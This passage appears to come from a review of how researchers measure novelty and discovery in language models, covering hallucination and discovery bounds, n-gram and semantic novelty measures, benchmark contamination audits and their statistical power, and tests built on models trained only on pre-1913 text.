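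They tested the idea by having language models determine whether a hidden subset of positions in a row of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. After training on subsets of two to five positions, ordinarily fine-tuned models got 52.9% right on subsets of six, barely better than guessing. Models using the new method, in which they first looked for a suitable known task and transformation, got 66.1%, and models told which known task to start from got 100%. In a second test, models had to work out combinations of two text operations, such as interlacing a word with its reverse and then removing the vowels. Accuracy was 19.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 30.2% with step-by-step reasoning and a vote over 16 answers, 45.3% with the new method, and 76.0% when the researchers supplied the right operations. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right known task or operations.

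Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study a related case in which the training data varies one factor at a time. Suppose a laboratory has tested drug A alone and drug B alone, each at doses from 0 to 10. The combination of 10 and 10 is outside the training support, but each dose is within the tested range. Šola and colleagues prove that the single-drug data can determine the effects of all such combinations if the effects follow a particular kind of equation. Among other things, random variation must enter before the drugs interact, and its influence on the result must always run in the same direction. Their neural networks do not enforce all of these conditions, so the guarantee does not automatically cover the networks.

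Reachability is closer than density or distance to what people mean when they say a model has "only recombined" what it knew. But it needs a limit on the number of steps, because every computer program is a chain of basic operations and every formal proof is a chain of standard inferences from axioms. Without one, the lemma from 1974 was reachable from any logic textbook, and so is every theorem that anyone will ever prove. Ousherovitch and Wang mostly study a single step, where the definition excludes some results.

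### Missing mass

A statistician can ask how much of the training distribution is absent from the training data, rather than classifying one case at a time. This quantity, called the missing mass, is the total probability of everything that does not appear in the training data.

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. It is now called the Good–Turing estimate, after Good and Alan Turing. Suppose an ecologist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The estimate is 12/100, so the next butterfly has roughly a 12% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. To see why, suppose you take one butterfly out of the net at random. The chance that no other butterfly in the net shares its species is exactly 12%, and catching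 a 101st butterfly is nearly the same situation as catching the 100th.

Kalai and Vempala apply this estimate to facts in training data. Their monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents. For independent samples, the estimate's error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of documents.

### Why unseen statements are mostly false

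Kalai and Vempala try to explain why models hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a person had for lunch last Tuesday, that can't be worked out from other facts. They assume that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training data contains no errors, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true.

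They also need the notion of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if statements that it generates with a given probability occur in the world's documents with that same probability on average. A calibrated model therefore has to reserve some probability for facts it has not seen, roughly as much as the missing mass. But it cannot tell unseen facts from unseen falsehoods, and since there are far more falsehoods, nearly all of the reserved probability goes to them. With μ for the monofact rate, c for the calibration error and N for the number of documents, their bound is

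hallucination rate ≥ μ − c − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N).

Here falsehoods outnumber facts by a factor of at least e^s, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 documents, a monofact rate of 12%, perfect calibration, a very large s and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.054. So with 95% confidence, at least 6.6% of the model's statements are false.

Das and Srivastava show that little of this depends on calibration. Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million statements that the training data lacks. Under the same assumptions, any particular unseen statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. A model that gives any probability to unseen statements therefore hallucinates with at least 99.9% probability. In this setting, a model can be sure of never being wrong only if it sticks to statements in its training data.

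They also found that innovation and hallucination rates rose together in very simple language models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. But the human and model judges assessed only whether each output could be a review, so "hallucination" there meant something closer to gibberish than falsehood.

Kalai and Vempala's bound excludes facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule. They also point out that later training can reduce hallucination while worsening calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025) found in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* that the numerical relationship between monofacts, calibration and hallucination varied a lot with the model and data. They also note that calibration error depends on the true distribution of facts, which researchers usually cannot observe.

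### A ceiling and a floor for discovery

A discovery is a true statement that the training data did not contain. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model would almost never make one, because every unseen statement has the same tiny chance of being true. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop that assumption for some statements. They divide the statements absent from the training data into a frontier of plausible candidates and an arbitrary remainder. Given the training data, each statement on the frontier has a chance between α and β of being true. The remainder is almost entirely false, and the model cannot pick out the few truths in it.

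The expected number of errors per discovery is therefore fixed by the chance that each frontier statement is true. If that chance is one in two, the model will make on average one false statement for each discovery, and if it is one in ten, the model will make nine.

Their ceiling on the expected share of discoveries in a model's output is

discovery rate ≤ β × (μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N)).

The part in brackets is the most probability the model can give to the frontier. The missing mass limits this probability if the model is calibrated, and the other two terms allow for calibration error and for chance in the sampling of documents. Multiplying by β gives the largest part of that probability that can fall on true statements. With the same 10,000 documents, 12% monofacts, perfect calibration, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the square root is √(3 × 4.09/10,000), or about 0.035, because the natural logarithm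 of 60 is about 4.09. The ceiling is 0.5 × (0.12 + 0.035), or about 0.078, so at most about 7.8% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

There is also a floor, found by multiplying α by the share of the model's unseen statements that belong to the frontier and by a quantity much like Kalai and Vempala's lower bound. If α is 0.1 and that share is one half, the floor in this example is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.066, or about 0.3%. The ceiling is more than twenty times the floor, so together they are a rough guide at best. But both rise with the monofact rate, so an experiment could test whether models trained on data with more one-off facts discover more.

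### Experiments with materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues ran this experiment with two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, the model received a list of chemical elements, some required properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. The test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cut-offs.

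The researchers varied the monofact rate, the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained each model first on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 more with written reasoning from Claude Opus 5, a stronger model. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 21.3% at a monofact rate of 0% to 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. The overall gain is much larger than the standard errors, which were below one point, but most of it came above a monofact rate of 50%. Removing the crystal structure from the input lowered the scores to 13.9%, 15.3% and 20.6% but left the gain about the same.

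In the genomics task, each model saw a stretch of 200 DNA bases and had to find the single edit that would produce specified changes in gene activity in three types of human cell. The models trained on 20,000 examples, then on 4,000 more. The data came out in October 2024, again after the models' cut-offs. The researchers held back a random portion of it for testing. Discovery rose steadily with the monofact rate here too, for both models, whether they had one attempt or sixteen.

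A dataset with more one-off combinations usually has more variety too, which could explain the higher success rate. To test this, the researchers built materials training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations. The success rate still rose as the monofact rate went from 0% to 40%, which makes variety a less likely explanation. Giving the model more or less reasoning changed the scores, but the trend remained. The trend disappeared when the model trained on the same examples for three or five passes. Calibration error grew with the monofact rate, as expected from the theory. Adding DNA data with many monofacts to the materials data helped slightly, but DNA data alone did not.

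### What the ceiling depends on

These experiments support the advice to keep one-off examples in training data. They are weaker evidence for the ceiling itself, partly because the theorem counts statements that appear once, while the materials experiment counted combinations of elements. Hydrogen and oxygen form both water and hydrogen peroxide, so a dataset can repeat a combination without repeating a formula. The theorem also concerns random samples of documents, whereas the researchers picked examples to reach a chosen rate.

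The main materials test also fell outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem limits discovery under the distribution that produced the training data, and the 2025 formulas were a noticeably different mix. On those formulas, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were absent from the training data whatever the monofact rate, so the gain came from replacing wrong answers with right ones. But on unseen formulas from the 2024 copy, discoveries and errors rose together, as the theory predicts. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this difference to the change in distribution.

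The ceiling depends heavily on β. Raising β from 0.5 to nearly 1 doubles the ceiling in the worked example, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that β is hard to estimate. The ceiling would also rise, from 7.8% to about 23%, if later training left a model with a calibration error of 0.3. The proof further requires that, when statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, no group contains both a training statement and a frontier statement. A model that gives a good new hypothesis about the same probability as a familiar fact could break this condition, and one might hope that a capable scientific model would give such probabilities.

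It is also unclear how far the theory applies beyond facts that have to be observed. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that discoveries often begin as plausible guesses and so are neither arbitrary nor derivable by rule. That seems right for many new materials, but it fits mathematics less well, because a theorem follows from its axioms whether or not any document states it. They mention that, during their work, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. An evaluator probably would have learned little about whether that was possible by counting one-off facts in the training data.

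Even if every term were known, the ceiling would apply to a model's average output, so a ceiling of 0.1% would still allow a thousand discoveries in a million statements. In the worked example, the figure of 7.8% is the same whether a particular formula from the model is a copy, a mistake or a discovery. To find out which, an evaluator has to search the training data for the formula and then test whether the material exists.

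## Searching training text and auditing for contamination

A chemical formula is easy to search for because there are only a few standard ways to write it. A proof or a program can take many forms, but researchers usually look only for identical sequences of words, which a computer can find quickly even in a large dataset. An evaluator without access to the training data can only test whether the model behaves as if it had seen a particular text, and the evidence is often weak.

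### Counting new word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A text's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that appear nowhere in the training data. Suppose the training data consists of two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "a dog slept on the sofa", and a model writes "the dog sat on the sofa".

| Length | Sequences in the sentence | New sequences | Novelty |
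|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | none | 0% |
| 2 words | 5 | "the dog", "dog sat" | 40% |
| 3 words | 4 | "the dog sat", "dog sat on" | 50% |
| 4 words | 3 | all three | 100% |

Longer sequences are more likely to be new, and no single length is correct, so researchers report results for a range of lengths. They also compare the model's text with fresh human writing, because people repeat familiar phrases too.

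In 2021, McCoy and colleagues compared model-generated text with training data using a set of analyses called RAVEN. In text from models trained on Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in human-written articles held back from training. For sequences of more than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. Even so, GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of over 1,000 words. Most of the passages that models copied appeared more than once in their training data. For example, three models reproduced a 100-word passage that occurs 56 times in the Wikipedia data, which includes 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition.

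Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, repeated the exercise on the Pile, a public dataset about 30 times as large as GPT-2's training set. For each token in a text, their index finds the longest sequence ending there that also occurs in the training data, and search time does not grow with the size of the dataset. They tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. In text from the largest model, 8% of two-token sequences were new, compared with 5% in human text written after the Pile's cut-off date. For ten-token sequences, the figures were 93% and 98%. This is the reverse of RAVEN's pattern, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and datasets may explain the difference.

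They also found that text from larger models was less novel. The average longest match grew from about 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest, perhaps because larger models have more capacity to memorise. RAVEN had found no clear effect of size. Some of the copied text was boilerplate, such as the opening of a software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

The choice of human text as a baseline matters a lot. Merrill and colleagues first tried the Pile's own validation set, which is supposed to be separate from the training data, but 13.6% of its documents shared a run of 100 tokens with that data. A similar problem may affect *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which gave models the beginnings of scientific abstracts and searched a large public corpus for both the models' continuations and the human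 originals. The average matching run was 12.2 words for the human originals, 8.8 for a base model's continuations and 6.3 for a post-trained model's. Post-training seems to reduce copying, but the human figure may be so high because the corpus contains some of the original abstracts.

### Why paraphrases and gibberish score as new

If a model had read the 1974 proof of the lemma and restated it in different words and notation, nearly all the longer n-grams in the restatement would be new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, try to fix this by comparing meanings. They split the training data of SmolLM, a family of small open models, into chunks and compute an embedding for each. For each output, they retrieve the 100 nearest chunks and use a more precise model to score how similar those chunks are to the output. They then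 divide the score by the typical score for human writing of the same kind and length. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as human text is, and lower numbers mean more novelty.

On this measure, too, the larger SmolLM2 models were less novel than the smaller ones, while training models to follow instructions made them more novel. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense is "trivially" novel, so they count only correct answers in their question-answering tests. One of their examples shows how much the results depend on that filter. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, a base model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51, where a lower score means more novel. Davydov and colleagues describe both answers as correct, but the second seems to conflict with the benchmark's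 reference answer that the gum passes through.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether n-gram novelty tracks creativity. They asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions from magazine fiction and from models. To count as creative, an expression had to make sense on its own, fit its context and be original. Expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty failed to meet these criteria in about 91% of ratings. One that failed was GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A writer judged the human line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative in context, although its word sequences are common. Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely on average to be rated creative, but the measure is a poor way to pick out individual creative phrases.

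*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the share of unseen n-grams with a quality score from another language model by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. Text with 90% unseen n-grams but a quality score of 0.1 out of 1 gets 0.18. Making a model's word choices more random raised the combined score at first, then lowered it as quality collapsed.

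The combined score also changes the apparent effect of model size. On a task about solving practical problems with everyday objects, an open model with 7 billion weights scored higher than one with 1 billion. Quality rose from 0.28 to 0.46, while the share of unseen five-token sequences rose only from 51% to 52%. So whether larger models count as more novel depends partly on whether the definition of novelty includes quality.

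### How contamination audits work

Evaluators often care more about whether a test measured ability or recall than about whether one output is new. Contamination means that test items, or close versions of them, appear in a model's training data. An audit checks for contamination.

The most direct method is overlap matching, which only someone with the training data can use. *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) describes a typical procedure for a small model. A program first finds training examples that share 13 consecutive tokens with an item from one of six tests. It then measures the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and rejects the example if the resulting overlap ratio is at least 0.60. The procedure removed 23 of about three million examples, though Li calls it "not a proof of zero contamination".

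Overlap matching produces both false positives and false negatives. False positives occur because documents that were never in the training data still share stock phrases with it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a collection of known training and non-training texts, reports an average 13-token overlap of about 5% between the non-training texts and the training data, and about 9% for computer code. Matching can also miss copied text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic test, in data used to train the open model Olmo 3, even though its developers had screened for contamination. The developers have since corrected the error.

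An auditor without access to the training data can try membership inference, which means guessing whether an item was in that data from how well the model predicts each of the item's tokens. Training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, so unusually good predictions suggest that the item was included. But some sentences are easy to predict even when the model wasn't trained on them.

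*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) measured how much of the signal comes from training. It used two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and a public index that counts exact copies of a sentence in each family's training data. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* might appear about 100 times in one dataset and 10 times in the other. If exposure matters, the family trained on more copies should predict the sentence relatively better. Comparing the same sentence across two models removes most of the effect of some sentences being easier to predict than others.

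Across 747 sentences from six novels, the correlation was about −0.08 for the models with roughly 7 billion weights, where −1 would be a perfect relationship, so exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. Membership inference worked much better on famous lines, which typically had about 1,200 copies each, but the test included only twelve of them. Both datasets also contain many copies of famous lines, so the comparison cannot separate exposure from fame.

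The choice of unseen sentences can also create a false signal. Researchers often make an unseen sentence by changing one word of a real one. In more than 90% of Nik Khah's pairs, the model preferred the original, but by about the same margin whether the original had appeared in the training text once or a hundred times. The preference therefore came from the author's better choice of word. Replacing the edited sentences with newly written ones in a different style raised the method's apparent accuracy on the famous lines from 0.83 to 0.94, although the model and the lines were unchanged. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

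The published order of a test's questions can provide a cleaner comparison. This order is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the test file should not favor it over any other. In a method that Oren and colleagues introduced in 2024, the auditor joins the questions into one long text, measures the probability the model assigns to it, and repeats the measurement with the questions shuffled. If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to each of 99 random shuffles, the chance of this happening without contamination is 1 in 100.

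The order test needs no separate set of unseen questions, but it works only if the order is arbitrary. A model might assign a higher probability to a list sorted from easy to hard simply because that order reads more naturally. The test can also miss contamination if the training data contained the questions separately or in a different order. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that need token probabilities, which major providers increasingly withhold.

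An auditor who can see only a model's answers can rewrite the questions and compare scores. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly but only 70 of the rewritten versions. Memorised wording could explain the drop, but so could rewrites that are harder or less clear. Comparing results question by question helps, because the net drop of 10 might consist of 18 questions that the model got right only in the original wording and 8 that it got right only after the rewrite. Memorising the originals cannot explain those 8. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports changes in both directions and concludes that some apparent contamination may be sensitivity to phrasing.

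Even a real drop in score does not show how many questions leaked. ConStat, a method from 2024, estimates how much contamination has inflated a score. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that this inflation is not the same as the share of questions that leaked. A leak does not raise the score if the model would have answered the question correctly anyway.

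### How often audits give the right answer

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods on 25 models. In 335 cases where they knew whether the model had trained on the data, the methods were right in 201 (60%).

LLM Dataset Inference combines weak signals of training-set membership from hundreds of items to test whether the suspect items are more likely to have been in the training data than a reference set known to be unseen. When there is no reference set, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small model to write a synthetic one. CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset in the prompt before the item being tested. This extra example usually helps the model predict text from an unfamiliar dataset, because it shows the format and vocabulary, but it adds little and may interfere if the model has memorised the dataset. The CoDeC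 score is the share of items for which the extra example lowers the model's confidence.

In one experiment, Zarzecki and colleagues applied all three detection methods to samples of 2,000 documents from the Pile, using four sizes of Pythia. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, CoDeC in 16 and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC was right half the time because it flagged every sample as contaminated, and half of them came from the training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference rose to 23 of 32 when its reference texts came from a model trained on much more data. Two thousand documents are too few to train a model to write convincing reference texts, and most test sets are no larger than that.

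The success of LLM Dataset Inference depended on a well-matched reference set. For the open model OLMo 2, Zarzecki and colleagues used each test's own held-out questions as the reference. The method then flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP at all three model sizes, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither. They suggest that the training and held-out questions differed in difficulty or style. Among specialised medical models, the method missed the training questions of one medical exam in every model that had used them. The overall figure of 60% therefore averages quite different situations, and an auditor needs to know which one applies.

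Lau and colleagues adapted CoDeC to models that return only text. At each of 16 positions in a document, their program asks the model for the next token twice, once with extracts from three similar documents in front and once without. It counts how often the extracts turn a wrong prediction into a right one and how often they do the reverse. Auditing 100 documents takes 3,200 queries. Adding the extracts changes the result at only about 10% of all positions, so to avoid wasting queries, the program picks positions where the document and the extracts share wording.

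On 11 open base models, the method detected 89% of the datasets used in training, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while earlier text-only methods scored between 0.56 and 0.73. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in date and style may have made the task easier.

The method worked much less well on commercial models. Lau and colleagues could not get reliable results from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually answered as an assistant instead of continuing the document. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably been in the training data scored close to material from 2026 that probably had not. This is partly because a strong model predicts common text well with or without extra context. If few predictions change, the score is based on very little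 evidence, so this kind of audit may get weaker as models improve.

### The power of an audit

An audit's power is the probability that it detects contamination when it is present. A negative result means little unless the auditor knows the power, which depends on how much of the test leaked.

Suppose an audit scores every item for familiarity and averages the scores over m items. The model has seen a fraction α of the items, and seen items score e standard deviations higher than unseen ones on average. The contamination raises the average by αe standard deviations, while chance moves it by about 1/√m. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, Shihab and colleagues give the approximation

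m ≈ (2.49/(αe))².

If e is 0.5 and the whole test leaked, 25 items are enough. If only a tenth of it leaked, the auditor needs about 2,500 items. On a 500-item test, the audit reaches 80% power only if at least 22% of the items leaked.

Better statistics can help only up to a point. Let ρ be the value of e for the best possible way of scoring the model's responses. Shihab and colleagues prove that

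power ≤ false-alarm rate + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1).

Suppose 10 items of a 1,000-item test leaked, ρ is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The part under the square root is about 0.105, so the power can't exceed about 21%, no matter how the auditor analyses the results. This limit applies to audits of a model's behaviour. Someone who can search the training data can find all ten items if their wording has not changed.

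The first formula also underestimates the sample size needed when it calls for few items. Shihab and colleagues checked it in nine experiments that met their validity conditions, and the actual power was between 1% and 74% instead of the intended 80%. Simulating the full audit in advance worked better. It produced a sample size for eight of the nine experiments, with actual power between about 79% and 92%, and no recommendation for the ninth. But an auditor needs examples of seen and unseen items to run the simulation or to estimate e, and outsiders usually have neither for a closed model.

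### How far a negative result should lower suspicion

Suppose an audit detects 60% of contaminated tests and falsely flags 5% of clean ones. An evaluator uses it on 1,000 tests, half of them contaminated. It flags 300 of the contaminated tests and 25 of the clean ones, so 200 contaminated tests and 475 clean tests pass. About 30% of the 675 tests that pass are therefore contaminated. An evaluator who initially thought a particular test had a 50% chance of being contaminated should still think the chance is about 30% after the audit finds nothing.

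A positive result from the same audit is much more informative, because 300 of the 325 flagged tests (about 92%) are contaminated. That figure depends on the 5% false-alarm rate, which a poorly matched reference set can raise considerably, as it did with MMLU and DROP.

With a detection rate of 89%, as in Lau and colleagues' experiments on open models, a negative result would lower the suspicion from 50% to about 10%. With the 21% ceiling in the ten-item example, the suspicion would fall only to about 45%. The remaining suspicion also depends on the initial suspicion. If the test has been on the web for years and the evaluator starts at 90%, a negative result from the 60% audit lowers the suspicion only to about 79%.

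A second audit could reduce a suspicion of 30% to about 15% if it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent. Often they won't be, since two methods that both measure how confidently a model predicts a text will probably miss many of the same cases.

### What a clean audit leaves open

Even a very accurate audit detects only the kind of exposure it is designed to detect. Shihab and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on 200 reading-comprehension questions, with four copies of each, and measured how much more familiar these became than similar questions left out of training. On a common scale, the increase was 1.01 for the exact text, 0.70 for a paraphrase and 0.44 for a version with the words shuffled. Training on the answers alone produced no detectable increase. The experiment used one small model, and the four conditions did not involve equal amounts of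 text, but it suggests that an audit designed to find verbatim copies will have less power to detect rewritten ones.

Rewritten copies of test questions seem to be common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data for items that pose the same task as a test question or supply the key idea for solving it. They used embeddings to find similar texts, then had a language model judge the closest ones. They found such items for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

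Standard filters removed few of the duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of those from CodeForces, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.6%. The MBPP result is less alarming because the exercises include routine tasks, such as flattening a nested list, that many programming tutorials probably cover. A model that learned to do this from a tutorial has learned something useful, even if the test gives little information about how it would handle harder programs.

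Training on duplicates can also raise scores on questions that have no duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It did not rise on a different reasoning test, so the model may have learned the style of MuSR without getting better at reasoning in general. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the other test, so the lack of improvement is hard to interpret.

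They then mixed rewritten MuSR questions into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how common such duplicates naturally are. Scores on the MuSR questions without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. The duplicates were artificial, and the search had found no natural ones for MuSR. The result shows how much a small amount of rewritten material could matter, but it does not measure how much of Olmo 3's published score is due to contamination.

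*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that solution fragments, forum discussions and text generated by other models can point a model towards an answer even after a developer has removed every copy of the question from its training data. It is often unclear whether to call this contamination or learning. A textbook proof that uses the same trick as a test question is normal study material, but a blog post that works through the test question with the numbers changed is much closer to an answer key. An audit could miss both, so a clean result does not show that the model found the method itself.

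Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by writing new questions after a model's training ends. Developers can also replace a test that may be contaminated, as OpenAI did with a hacking benchmark. But a model with web access can find answers during the test. An audit of the training data would not detect this, since the answer may have gone online after training finished, for example if someone scanned the 1974 conference volume last week. The evaluator therefore has to block the relevant pages or check the search log.

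## Tests made of material the model could not have seen

Writing new questions after a model's training ends is one way of holding out by time, which means testing a model only on facts, problems or events dated after its training data stops. The materials experiment described earlier also held out by time. It used formulas that entered a public database after both models' cutoff dates. If the dates are right, the model cannot have memorised the answers, so the evaluator doesn't need to search the training data for them.

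Whether a model could have seen an answer depends on when the answer first became available, which can be long before the question was written. A question written yesterday about the lemma from 1974 has an answer more than fifty years old. Some events after a model's training cutoff are also easy to predict. A model trained on text up to 2024 could correctly answer that Italy would host the 2026 Winter Olympics, because the organisers had announced it in 2019. An evaluator therefore needs to know how well someone could do on the test using only information from before the cutoff.

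### What to settle before the test

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models try to settle unsolved mathematical conjectures. The test's rules cover most of what an evaluator has to decide in advance.

The first issue is the model's cutoff date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that reported and effective cutoffs can differ, so a developer's published date is not always reliable. It therefore helps to leave some margin between the published cutoff and the test material. All the conjectures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) were open in August 2026, and its results page lists June as the latest published cutoff of any model tested by the end of October.

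Epoch AI also blocks web access and instead gives the models an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The models work without human help. A person who knows the answer can give it away through hints, and even a person who doesn't can tell a model which of its ideas is worth pursuing.

The number of attempts and the budget need limits too. Epoch AI allows one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. During the first run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved a famous conjecture at a cost of $405. The attempt went over budget because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and Epoch AI's meter used a cheaper model's prices instead. Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score. They admit that the correction is imperfect, since the meter showed the model about $140 still available when it had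 really spent its $300.

### Models trained only on old text

An evaluator can test a model on past discoveries by training it only on text written before them. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's library.

Ordinary post-training would have undermined the cutoff, because its sample answers usually come from living people or modern models. Luo and colleagues accepted a sample answer only if its words appeared in a passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They used Claude Opus to write some of the matching questions, then had people check those questions for knowledge from after the cutoff.

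To check whether the cutoff held, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and looked for knowledge that the model should lack. They first measured how improbable a description of each event was under each model, in bits per byte. If a model gives a 50-byte description a probability of 1 in 2^100, for example, the score is 100/50, or 2 bits per byte. For the historical models, the average score began to rise around the cutoff and was higher for later events. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model that was probably trained on text about all of them, the score stayed roughly flat. But an average over a decade would barely change if text about a few events had leaked into the training data.

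For the second check, Luo and colleagues quizzed each model on whether it knew about an event, what it was and when it happened. They dropped questions that contained a year or that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could not answer correctly, which left 1,744. Gemini also marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information beyond the wording of the question, while the relaxed standard did not require the year. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models after post-training.

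| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Under the relaxed standard, TypewriterLM correctly answered about a fifth of the questions about events before 1913. If later events had leaked in full, it would probably have answered about a fifth of those questions too. Of 1,168 later events, it gave a strictly correct answer about one and met the relaxed standard for about seven, or 0.6%, which suggests about 3% of a full leak. This estimate is rough, and may be too high if some of the seven answers were good guesses from the wording of the question.

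Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Their filter used the main date in each library record. For a journal or other series, that date can be the year of the first volume, so later volumes of a series that began before 1913 could get through. Scanned books also carry modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' notes, which the researchers tried to remove. One earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930 correctly named Roosevelt as the US president in 1936, although he first won the office in 1932. Luo and colleagues warn that later social attitudes could also have leaked in, and that a quiz about events would not detect them.

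One reason to keep text from after the cutoff date out of a model's training data is the "Einstein test", an idea associated with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A developer would train a model only on what physicists knew before general relativity, then see whether it arrived at the theory. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so a cutoff of 1913 is about right.

TypewriterLM would be a poor candidate for this test, though. Its training text is all in English, while much of the relevant physics was in German, and only 0.13% of it comes from the Royal Society's scientific papers (the Harvard books include some science too). Before post-training, it got 27.9% on a set of harder grade-school science questions, where guessing among four options would get 25%. A model at that level would almost certainly fail to find general relativity, and its failure wouldn't show what stronger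 models could do. A success would be hard to trust because physicists publish in journals, the kind of series the filter missed, and one volume from the wrong year could contain the theory.

### Asking a modern model to pretend

Training a new model for every cutoff is expensive, so some researchers instead instruct a modern model to act as if it knew of nothing after a certain date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 900 historical events from the thirteenth century onwards, all of which the model could date correctly. They gave it a pretend cutoff zero to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred, to which the right answer was always no.

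Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly 72% of the time with a plain instruction. This rose to 89.5% when the model first had to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. But a model that answered no to everything would have scored 100%, so the test measures how well a model follows the instruction more than what it doesn't know.

Asai and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about outcomes that depended on later events, without asking about those events directly. GPT-4o chose the right answer for its pretended date 50.5% of the time with the plain instruction and 66.4% with the two recall steps. When told to think step by step, it scored 25.1%. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered Llama's score, from 39.0% to 32.6%, but hardly changed gpt-oss-120b's. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning brings back facts from after the cutoff.

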